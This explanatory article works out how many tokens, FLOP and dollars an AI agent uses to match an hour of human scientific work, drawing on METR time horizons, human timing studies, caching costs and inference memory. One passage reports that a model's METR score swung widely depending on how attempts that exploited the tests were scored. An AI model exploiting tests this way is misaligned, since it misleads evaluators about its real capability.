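# Tokens and inference compute needed to match an hour of human scientific work

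## Researcher-hours, tokens, computation and dollars

The resources an AI system uses for scientific work can be measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), computation or dollars. A conversion factor gives the amount of any of these that the system uses to do what a qualified researcher does in an hour. Forecasters want this factor so that they can convert a stock of computer chips into an equivalent number of staff. It also matters for power supply. According to *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, future electricity demand depends partly on how many tokens AI systems use per unit of useful work, and this variable has been measured less than others.

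No single number of tokens matches an hour of human scientific work. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the tokens in a human working day in two ways, as a step towards counting the "digital workers" that OpenAI's chips could run. The first estimate assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 30,000 tokens an hour. The second was based on GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, which typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. The second figure is about 3 to 33 times the first, but both are reasonable because the ratio varies with the task. GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than human thinking time would suggest, and can need many more for debugging a program. A usable estimate therefore has to specify the kind of work, the model, which tokens are counted and what check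 the result had to pass.

### Tokens, agents and FLOP

OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. The rule is loose because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the tokenizer in newer Claude models produces about 30% more tokens from the same text, so a million tokens from a newer Claude model represent less text than a million from an older one.

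Output tokens are the tokens a model generates. They include the reasoning trace, which is the text the model produces while working towards an answer. Users often don't see this text, but OpenAI bills it at the output rate, so even a one-line answer can be expensive. Input tokens are the tokens the model reads, such as instructions, documents and search results. Cached input, which the provider has stored after processing it in an earlier call, costs a fraction of the normal input price.

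Caching matters because of agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools such as a code interpreter and reading the results. At each call, the model reads all or most of the record of the run so far. After a few dozen calls, the input is much larger than the output, but nearly all of the input is repeated text.

Inference means running a trained model. Its computing work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers (FLOP/s is the number of them per second). A model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers set during training. Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, because the chip multiplies each parameter by a value from the previous step and adds the product to a running sum. Erdil (2025) bases the cost model in *Inference economics of language models* on this count. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025)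 uses the same method for training, where the multiplier is larger because training also runs a backward pass through the model.

Many models use only some of their parameters on any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to a few of the many parallel blocks. The textbook case is Mixtral 8x7B, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through: it has 47 billion parameters, but the router picks two experts out of eight, and only about 13 billion parameters are active for a given token. The chips have to hold all 47 billion in memory. The arithmetic follows the 13 billion. Hence the rule:

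FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which gives 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token under the rule of two FLOP per active parameter. Erdil states this rule for short texts, where relating each new token to the earlier ones (the "attention" step) takes negligible computation. In a long agent run, that computation is no longer negligible, so the rule gives a lower bound.

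### The conversion factor

Suppose that an agent uses T tokens in an average attempt at a task, that a stated check accepts the result with probability p, and that the task takes a qualified person h hours. Then:

conversion factor = T / (p × h)

The formula divides by p because failed attempts also use tokens. An agent that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, so the token count for each accepted result includes three failed attempts. Replacing T with FLOP or dollars per attempt gives FLOP or dollars per human-hour. Dollars per attempt divided by p alone is known as cost-of-pass.

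An invented case shows the formula at work. An agent takes on a data analysis that would occupy a researcher for four hours, and half of its attempts pass the check. In one attempt it calls the model 60 times. It reads 80,000 tokens of new material and writes 120,000, so the record of the run grows to 200,000 tokens and averages about 100,000. Sixty readings of that record come to 6 million tokens of cached input. At Anthropic's November 2026 prices for Claude Opus 5.5, the attempt costs $3.92:

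| | Tokens per attempt | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 120,000 | $20.00 | $2.40 |
| New input | 80,000 | $4.00 | $0.32 |
| Cached input | 6,000,000 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| Total | 6,200,000 | | $3.92 |

(Charges for writing text into the cache would add up to about 70 cents.) Each attempt is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 human-hours, so the factor per human-hour is half of each figure, which is 60,000 output tokens, 3.1 million tokens of all kinds, or $1.96. These two valid token counts for the same run differ about fifty-fold, so a claim that an hour of research "takes three million tokens" means little unless it specifies which tokens are counted.

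For the computation, suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters and so uses 200 billion FLOP per token. The provider doesn't reprocess the cached text, so only the 200,000 new tokens count. That makes 4 × 10^16 FLOP per attempt and 2 × 10^16 per human-hour. If we replace the assumed size with Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, the answer is between 1 and 6 × 10^16.

The success rate can matter more than all of this. If only one attempt in twenty passed, each attempt would be worth 0.2 human-hours, and per human-hour the same run would use 600,000 output tokens and cost $19.60. The formula has no finite answer at p = 0, which is appropriate because, as Epoch AI points out, people can do many tasks that current systems can't do with any amount of inference.

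A benchmark average can be a misleading estimate of p because success rates differ between tasks. In the data behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR is an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks for which it also estimates human times), a GPT-5 agent succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly two hours. But on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only on the tasks with mixed results. For a batch of tasks, it is safer to divide all the tokens used, including those from failed attempts, by the human-hours of the results that passed.

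### Three different hours

The h in the formula is the task's human-hours, meaning the time a qualified person needs to do it, however long the AI takes. METR's time horizon, also measured in human-hours, is the length of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026), a note on the method's limits by one of its main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace. OpenAI also sorts requests to Codex, its coding agent, by human-hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that the company estimated at more than eight hours of human work.

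Total human-hours measure the amount of work but not its difficulty. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A conversion factor from one-hour problems therefore gives a fairly good estimate of the inference needed for a thousand more such problems, but is of little use for a single project that takes a thousand hours.

Runtime hours measure the clock time for which an agent runs. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. The invented run above might last 40 minutes. Runtime is easy to log, which is perhaps why it is so often used in place of human-hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of its research staff. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly explains this as 24.8 hours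 of agent runtime per eight-hour day, often with agents running in parallel. That is not the same as three days of completed research. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) confuses runtime with human-hours. It allots a digital employee 57.6 million output tokens for a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens for every second of those hours, which is what an agent produces if it generates text without a pause. The post assumes, without establishing, how much human work that text represents.

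A researcher also spends paid time writing the brief, waiting for the run and checking the result. Suppose this takes 20 minutes per attempt in the invented case. Epoch AI puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour. At $75, the 20 minutes cost $25, over six times as much as the inference. An accepted result takes two attempts on average, so it costs about $50 in human time and $8 in inference, still far less than the $300 of human work it replaces. Epoch AI's comparison of $1 to $10 for GPT-5 with $50 to $100 for the engineer leaves out this human time and the failed attempts. Both omissions matter on long tasks. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in its research organisation had involved at least one human intervention.

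### Why the three units come apart

Tokens, computation and dollars need separate units because the computation per token and the price per FLOP both vary. Computation per token depends on model size. On Anthropic's price list, a million output tokens cost $50 from Claude Fable 5.1 and 50 cents from Claude Haiku 5.5 (for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens). Two systems could therefore use the same number of tokens on a task and differ a hundredfold in cost. The cheaper model will often fail where the more expensive one succeeds, so adjusting for p removes some of the saving.

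Prices also include a margin, and outsiders can't see how large it is. Erdil compared providers' prices for two open models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, with the cost of renting the chips, and found a mark-up that appeared to be less than a factor of two. Competition holds down the price of these models because any company can serve them, but nothing comparable holds down the price of a model that one firm controls.

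Even at cost, a provider pays for chip time rather than for arithmetic. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, which covers a single chip, a short text and no mixture of experts, the time per token is

chip-seconds per token = max( s × N / (b × B), 2 × N / C )

where N is the number of parameters, s the bytes that each one occupies, B the speed at which the chip reads its memory, C its FLOP/s, and b the batch, the number of requests that it serves at once. The second term is the 2-FLOP rule. The first is the time that the chip needs to fetch the parameters from memory, and all the requests in a batch share it. With large batches arithmetic sets the pace. If the batch is a quarter of the size at which the two terms are equal, the chip spends four times as long on each token while doing the same number of FLOP. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of this work,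 adds the time for chips to exchange data and the fixed delays of each step, and concludes that providers can sell faster output only at a higher cost per token. The price lists agree. As reported by Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the token price. The 2-FLOP rule gives the same figure in either mode.

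Token use and prices can also change at the same time. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it cut input and output prices by 20% from the previous Astra's, and the price of cached input by 60%, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). According to the company's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, the new model also used 22% fewer output tokens on one in-house test of professional projects, and cost less than a third as much as its predecessor on another test. The price cuts can't explain all of that saving, because even a run made up entirely of cached input would have cost 40% as much as before. How much they explain depends on cached input's share of the bill.

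Experiments are the largest cost that a token count leaves out. An agent can write a training script in 5,000 tokens, which cost ten cents at the Opus 5.5 price. Running that script on eight Nvidia H100 chips for twelve hours would cost $192, at the $2 per chip-hour that Erdil assumes. A human researcher would pay the same $192 to run it, so experiments don't affect the comparison as long as the AI runs the same ones as the person. Often it won't, since an agent that can start experiments cheaply may run more of them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing capacity for inference, for all its customers, and the rest for training and experiments. OpenAI says that computing capacity limits the pace of research, and may limit it more as agents take over more of the labour.

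An estimate starts with the human side, because any error in h passes directly into the result. Next come the agent's tokens, sorted by kind, and the memory that a long run occupies. Estimates based on the brain's computation and the speed of thought provide a rough independent check. The measurements begin with science and mathematics problems, for which human solving times exist, and then move to machine-learning research. Failed runs must then be counted too, and they matter more as the work moves from literature reviews to complete papers and then to open problems, where most attempts fail. Comparing fields and projecting how fast the factor is falling make sense only after these steps.

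## Timing the human side of the comparison

How long a task takes a person depends on who is timed, how much they already know about the project, what standard the result must meet, and whether the time spent by people who fail is counted. Reasonable choices can produce estimates several times apart for the same task.

The time a task takes can be measured only after setting a standard of performance. In a note on measures of capability, METR treats human performance as a curve that relates score to the time or money spent. Someone speeding up a program might cut its running time by a tenth in an hour and by a third in a week, so the time the task takes depends on the target speedup. For a problem with a single right answer, the curve is a step, and only the time to reach the step matters.

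Since the conversion factor counts the AI's failed attempts, a fair comparison would include human failures, but timing studies usually drop them. Suppose four contractors attempt the same analysis. Three succeed, in two, three and eight hours, and the fourth gives up after five. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office work, averages the two shortest valid times, which here gives 2.5 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for three people is the cube root of their product, or 3.6 hours. The ordinary mean is 4.3 hours. Dividing all 18 hours, including the failed attempt, by the three successes gives 6 hours per accepted result. If an AI system uses 600,000 output tokens per accepted result, the factor is 240,000 tokens per human-hour with the 2.5-hour figure and 100,000 with the 6-hour figure.

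### METR's timed attempts

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, gives an unusually detailed account of human timing, based on over 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Its 170 tasks included 97 from HCAST, a suite of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. One is to repair the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation (nine minutes), and another is to rewrite a trading program to run 30 times faster on a graphics chip (eight hours). The rest were 66 actions lasting seconds and seven machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench, each assigned a fixed length of eight hours.

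For HCAST, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants.

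METR based its HCAST task times only on the 286 usable successes from about 460 attempts. It dropped the failures because many seemed to come from causes that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise, and because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. But dropping them makes the task times too short, particularly for the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. If the discarded attempts had lasted as long as the successful ones, including them would have raised the human-hours by about 60%. The true correction is probably smaller, since some people gave up early and METR excluded other attempts for breaches such as using forbidden AI tools.

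Kwa and colleagues also scored the contractors as if they were models. The contractors were paid for up to eight hours but succeeded half the time only on tasks of about 1.5 hours. METR considers this figure artificially low, for the reasons just given. Even so, an hour of paid work differs from an hour of completed work for people too.

The geometric mean suits METR's purpose because human times on a task tend to differ by multiples, and it predicts a model's success better than the ordinary mean does. It is less suitable for a conversion factor, since an employer pays for all the hours worked, including those spent on slow attempts.

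Measured human times become scarce as tasks approach the length of real research. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January update of its task suite, increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and revised the human times of 26 tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. The eight-hour limit must be part of the reason, since emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* lists running out of time among the ways that people failed. A conversion factor therefore relies mostly on someone's judgement of h for a day's work, and almost entirely for a week's work.

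### From task times to a time horizon

METR turns the task times into a horizon by fitting a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log H − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, H is the agent's 50% horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals H, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, and in the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

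If every human time in the suite were double the true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the growth rate would stay the same. Similarly, a constant error in h makes the level of a conversion factor wrong without changing its trend.

The horizon describes performance on a particular set of tasks, mostly software tasks that a program can score and that involve no other people, in settings that rarely change unless the agent changes them. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a commentary on the Alignment Forum, notes that METR's paper discusses such gaps but that later debate has often overlooked them. The choice of tasks matters even within software. The January 2026 update raised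 GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

Recent models are also too capable for the suite to measure well, and METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts that exploited the tests. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

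A horizon also doesn't include a token count. Two agents with the same horizon can differ tenfold in how many tokens they use, so the horizon helps show where p is likely to be high, but T still has to be measured.

### Outsiders and maintainers

METR's contractors were skilled, but they came to each task cold. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this mattered on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The repository's maintainers, the staff who look after the code, had already fixed the issues and recorded their times. Outside contractors attempted some of them too, and maintainers then graded the results as they would grade a colleague's work. Four issues have times for both groups:

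| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference | Contractor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing output folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | Acceptable as it stood |
| Change to a statistical resampling step | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | Needed changes first |
| One half of a double issue (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | Acceptable as it stood |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | Acceptable, with small flaws |

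METR reports that outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so the conversion factor depends on whose time is counted. Suppose a task takes a maintainer one hour and an outsider eight, and an agent uses 800,000 output tokens per accepted result. The conversion factor is then 800,000 tokens per maintainer-hour, or $16 at the Opus 5.5 output price, but 100,000 tokens per outsider-hour, or $2. A company that can generate 80 billion output tokens a day could claim to match either 12,500 maintainers or 100,000 outsiders working eight-hour days.

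An eightfold gap may be too large for a task of that length, however. The ratios in the table vary widely, but the differences are fairly similar, ranging from 64 to 93 minutes. This suggests that outsiders need a fixed amount of time to find their way around unfamiliar code. If that time were always 80 minutes, an outsider would need 2.3 times as long as a maintainer on a one-hour task but only 1.2 times as long on an eight-hour one. Four issues are too few to establish this, and the true gap on the hardest issue was larger than the table shows because the contractor never produced an acceptable fix. In research, outsiders may also need months, rather than an hour, to acquire the knowledge they lack.

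An experienced team's own hours are the right divisor for judging whether an agent can replace that team, but an outsider's hours are better for predicting whether the agent will succeed. In METR's small test, the models' success rates were consistent with contractor times but not with maintainer times. For example, the models failed in about 30 attempts to add comments that a maintainer had added in five minutes. Those models, which dated from 2024, knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase, whereas the contractors often didn't know the tools.

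METR now advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as two hours for a new hire or freelancer. Its contractors are probably more skilled than the average engineer, which would shorten the measured times, but METR still thinks these times overestimate what an expert would need in everyday work. A forecast that uses h from METR's suite to estimate how many of a laboratory's senior staff the chips could replace treats a newcomer's hours as an expert's, and so probably overestimates the number.

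### Recall and expert estimates

Timed attempts are expensive, and prohibitively so for year-long projects. Asking the people who did the work how long it took is cheaper. Their estimates can cover months of effort and, unlike timed trials, reflect the knowledge they brought to the work. But they may misremember, or leave out hours that led nowhere. One set of recalled times comes from interviews with contributors to NanoGPT, a public project on training a small language model.

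When an AI did the work, nobody can recall how long it took a person, so someone has to estimate how long a person would have needed, and such estimates vary with the estimator. For *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, asked 126 users how long 258 completed sessions would have taken without Devin, then compared their answers with a model's estimates. About half of the remaining disagreement came from differences between users rather than between one user's sessions, partly because people judge time differently and partly because they work at different speeds. Cognition also had an interest in large estimates, and it acknowledges that users who knew they were talking to the company may have been biased.

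Experts also estimate how long work would take when nobody has done it yet. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias known as the planning fallacy. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that AI agents asked to forecast their own runtime mostly overestimate it. An expert's estimate also depends on assumptions about the worker. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that their contractors took longer than the annotators had estimated, especially on the easiest issues, where a few hours of preparation would make the most difference.

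Expert time estimates can be checked directly for ordinary software work. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* uses a dataset of tickets (written requests for a piece of work) from open-source projects, which includes developers' initial estimates and the hours they later logged. On a sample of 1,000 tickets, the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and logged times was 0.67. Taking logarithms makes an error of a given multiple count equally on short and long tasks. The square of this correlation is about 0.45, so estimates by people who knew the code account for about 45% of the variation in the logarithms of actual times. Estimates for research are unlikely to do better, because the steps are less familiar.

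### Estimates by a language model

A language model can estimate the length of thousands of tasks in an afternoon. OpenAI uses this method to estimate task length for Codex requests, so its accuracy matters.

Anthropic tested this method on the same 1,000 tickets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, read only the title and description of each. Its estimates correlated at 0.46 with the logged hours on a log scale, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. It ranked the tasks by length nearly as well as the developers did, with a rank correlation of 0.44 against their 0.50. Giving it ten worked examples hardly helped. The method is much more consistent than accurate. In a separate test on user conversations, Claude's answers to differently worded versions of the question had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93.

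The direction of the errors matters more than their size. Sonnet 4.5 overestimated the human time h for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones. Because tokens are divided by h, a researcher who relied on these estimates would find that tokens per human-hour rise with task length, even if the true factor were constant.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found similar compression when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated times for SWE-bench Verified, although the comparison there was with annotators' estimates. It also compared the models' estimates with recorded human times from Cybench, a set of problems taken from hacking competitions. Both models ranked the problems in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. Some of the excess may arise because Cybench records the time of the first person or team to solve each problem, and a fair estimate for a typical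 expert would be longer.

METR and Cognition gave their models much more to read, namely the record of a whole coding session:

| Test | Compared with | Cases | Log correlation | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Logged hours | 1,000 | 0.46 | Short tasks too long, long tasks too short |
| METR | Staff estimates | 34 | 0.83 | Mostly too long |
| Cognition | Users' estimates | 233 | 0.74 | Too short by about half, before correction |

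The higher correlations in the last two rows don't show that those models came closer to the true times. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the 34 comparison figures are staff estimates of how long the work would have taken them or a colleague, not measured times. Shape of Code's *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026) complains more generally that some papers train models on human estimates and then score them against more human estimates. Comparing models with human estimates can't reveal any bias the two share.

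METR's model overestimated times and Cognition's underestimated them, probably in part because of their instructions. METR asked its model how long an experienced engineer who knew the context would take, but its staff specialised in their tasks and so worked faster. Cognition told its model to be conservative, to assume the relevant expertise, and to count only the work that the user hadn't already specified. Cognition then roughly doubled the estimates to match its users' figures. About half of the corrected estimates were within a factor of two of those figures, but the users' total was still 1.4 times the model's because the correction was made on a logarithmic scale. If a two-hour estimate is equally likely to stand for one hour or four, the average is 2.5 hours, so the sum of many such estimates is too low.

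Liu and colleagues propose to infer human time without asking anyone, by estimating each task's difficulty from which models solve it and then using METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours. On METR's tasks, difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. On Cybench, counting only problems that at least one model had solved, 92.3% of the predictions fell between half and double the recorded time. This works better than asking a model, but it is a problem for a conversion factor because the models' successes then determine both p and h. A task that is hard for models but easy for people would be assigned too many human-hours, and an AI that solved it would get credit for more human work than the task requires.

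### Scientific work that timing leaves out

Most of these methods were developed on software tasks, which start with clear instructions and end with a test. Research has neither so reliably. Suppose that a scientist spends 40 hours reading, 120 on two approaches that fail, 30 on the analysis that works and 20 writing it up. Instruments run for another 60 hours while she does something else. The project has taken 210 hours of labour. An expert who sees only the finished paper may estimate 50, for the successful analysis and the writing, and a calendar would suggest 270. (The figures are invented.)

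Timed tasks include some of the reading. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to use a particular tool. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. But METR designed its tasks to need little background, so the recordings don't include anything like a week of reading papers. If an agent's run includes a literature search, the human-hours should include one too.

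Time spent on dead ends is easy to leave out of the human total. In its transcript study, METR gave no credit for failed or abandoned work because it wanted the time a person would need to produce the successful output. That is reasonable when the person would already have known which approach to take. In an exploratory project, the scientist couldn't have gone straight to the analysis that worked, and the 120 hours of dead ends were part of finding it. If the agent also had to find it, its failed attempts belong in T and the scientist's belong in h, which makes 210 hours the right comparison. If the prompt specified which analysis to run, 50 hours is closer.

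Waiting shouldn't count as labour when the researcher can do other work in the meantime. It still has a cost, and METR's note on capability measures recommends including the cost of experiments in what both people and agents spend. Waiting also limits how much time faster thinking can save. If an assay takes three days, an agent that plans it in a minute gets the result at almost the same time as a scientist who plans it in an hour.

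The estimate of human time depends most on whether it includes inherited work. A task taken from a research project comes with a question, a dataset, working instruments and often a hint that an answer exists, and other people may have spent years on these. Cognition's rule of crediting an agent only with what the user hadn't specified also works well for science. When an agent analyses an existing dataset, the comparison should count the analysis and exclude the years of data collection for both the agent and the human. Claims that a single run of an AI research system such as Kosmos does months of a scientist's work are especially sensitive to whether inherited work is counted, because choosing the question and gathering the data can take longer than everything that follows.

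## Counting tokens and memory in a long run

With the human-hours settled, the next quantity is T, the tokens used in an attempt. Most of them come from rereading the record of the run, which the harness (the program that runs the agent's loop) has to send again at every step because the model keeps nothing between calls. If each of n steps adds a tokens to the record, including tool results and the model's own output, the model reads a tokens at the first step, 2a at the second, and so on:

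total input = a + 2a + … + na = a × n(n + 1)/2

In a run of 200 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, the record ends at 400,000 tokens, but the model reads a total of 40.2 million tokens across all the steps. Doubling the run to 400 steps would raise that total to about 160 million. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes the same quadratic growth in agent applications.

This makes total tokens an awkward unit for the conversion factor. Suppose the 200-step run completes ten human-hours of work and the 400-step run completes twenty. Total tokens per human-hour rise from 4 million to 8 million, while output tokens per human-hour stay the same. Scaling a total-token figure from two-hour tasks up to a month of work will therefore give far too low an estimate, unless the harness shortens the record during the run.

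Even when the final length is fixed, the model reads fewer tokens if the run has fewer steps. If the same 400,000 tokens arrive in 50 steps of 8,000, the model reads only 10.2 million. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that among runs of similar length, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much. An agent that needs five files can avoid rereading its context four times by requesting them all in one step.

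### Cached input and the bill

Caching reduces the price of this rereading. *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains that the provider can reuse its stored work only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. A harness that put the current time at the top of every prompt would lose the discount on everything after the timestamp.

The table shows the cost of the 200-step run at Claude Opus 5.5's rates, assuming the model wrote 400 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step. Cached input often costs a tenth as much as new input, but for Opus 5.5 it costs a twentieth.

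| | Tokens | No caching | Cached at a tenth | Cached at a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text added to the record | 400,000 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Reread text | 39.8 million | $159.20 | $15.92 | $7.96 |
| Output | 80,000 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Total | | $162.40 | $19.12 | $11.16 |

The surcharge for writing text into the cache would add about 40 cents. Caching cuts the bill by about 90%, but rereading still makes up most of the remaining cost. Short runs benefit less because they reread less. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), whose runs used only tens of thousands of tokens, caching saved 35% in one version of the agent and 40% in another.

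Records of real use show a similar pattern. For *TraceLab* (2026), Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected records of their own work with Claude Code and Codex over about eight months, from 43 developers who used the agents for computer systems research. The models read 54.9 billion tokens, 52.6 billion of them from the cache, and wrote 187 million, or one for every 294 they read. At list prices, cached input made up 59.5% of the cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. An estimate based only on output tokens and their price would have missed almost nine-tenths of the bill.

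When a company reports only its total token use, readers also need the ratio of input to output to work out how many tokens were output. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Assuming 25 input tokens for each output token, Epoch AI estimated around a million output tokens per employee per day. With the ratio of 294 that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the same total gives about 80,000. Meta's true ratio is unknown, but it is probably lower than 294 because its staff also use AI for short questions.

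Caching is also difficult in scientific work because agents have to wait for experiments, and providers don't keep stored work for long unless the customer pays for it. *TokTier* (2026) used data from Zhu and colleagues to calculate that the cached share of a step's input averaged 96% after a pause of under a minute, 58% after 15 minutes to an hour, and 17% after more than an hour. Suppose an agent with a 200,000-token record starts a training run and returns three hours later. If the cache has expired, reading the record costs 80 cents instead of 4. This is small compared with the cost of the training run, but an agent that checks on an experiment once an hour could pay it dozens of times.

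### Variation between runs

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how much token use varies when the task stays the same. They ran eight models four times on each of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, using the open-source harness OpenHands. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question, mainly because of input tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they examined more closely, cached input accounted for the most tokens and the highest cost in every phase of the work.

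For a given model and issue, the run that used the most tokens out of four used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest on average, and up to 30 times as many. A single run is therefore weak evidence about T. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per issue than GPT-5. The ranking of models by token use was similar on the 230 issues that every model solved and the 100 that none solved, so it reflects differences between the models more than the difficulty of the issues.

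When Bai and colleagues ranked each issue's four runs by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The most expensive runs contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Token use is therefore a poor measure of work done. These results don't show that a larger token allowance is useless, because an agent that gets stuck will both use more tokens and be more likely to fail. Failed attempts also generally used more tokens than successful ones (about 2 million more for Kimi K2), so a value of T taken only from successes would be too low.

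The most awkward result for the conversion factor is that annotators' time estimates correlated only weakly with the agents' token use. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean that both put the issues in the same order. About 7% of the issues rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour. Some of this scatter comes from the human estimates, which were rough bands rather than measured times. But even with perfect human times, a factor measured on a few issues could be several times too high or too low for the next one, so it is safer to average over many tasks.

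Asking the agent to forecast its token use doesn't help much, because the models' predictions correlated at most 0.39 with the actual figures and were consistently too low. Bai and colleagues' dollar figures for GPT-5 need some care, because their printed formula prices cached input at a fifth of the normal rate, while the price list they quote puts it at a tenth. The discrepancy doesn't affect the token counts.

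### Reading a prompt and generating text

Rereading takes little compute because the model doesn't repeat the arithmetic, but it still uses memory, which becomes the main constraint in long runs. Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the new input at once. For each token it computes keys and values, lists of numbers that it later uses to find and draw on relevant earlier text. The chip stores them in the KV cache. In the second stage, called decoding, the model generates its output one token at a time, using the stored keys and values to compute each one.

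Prefill makes good use of the chip. Having fetched the model's parameters from memory, the chip applies them to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes longer than moving data. In decoding, the chip fetches the parameters again for every token it adds to a text. Serving many requests together spreads that cost, as in Erdil's formula. But each request has its own KV cache, and the chip has to read that too. If K is the size of one request's cache in bytes, the memory term of the formula becomes

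memory time per token = (s × N / b + K) / B

where, as before, s × N is the size of the parameters in bytes, b is the number of requests served at once and B is the speed at which the chip reads memory. A larger batch shrinks the first part but not K.

Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 GB, and each user's cache takes up 0.28 GB at 8,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the cache would be 3.5 GB, so reading the caches of about 140 users would take as long as reading the model. Beyond that point, adding users only slightly reduces the chip time per token. Epoch AI found that memory traffic took longer than arithmetic throughout decoding but less time throughout prefill.

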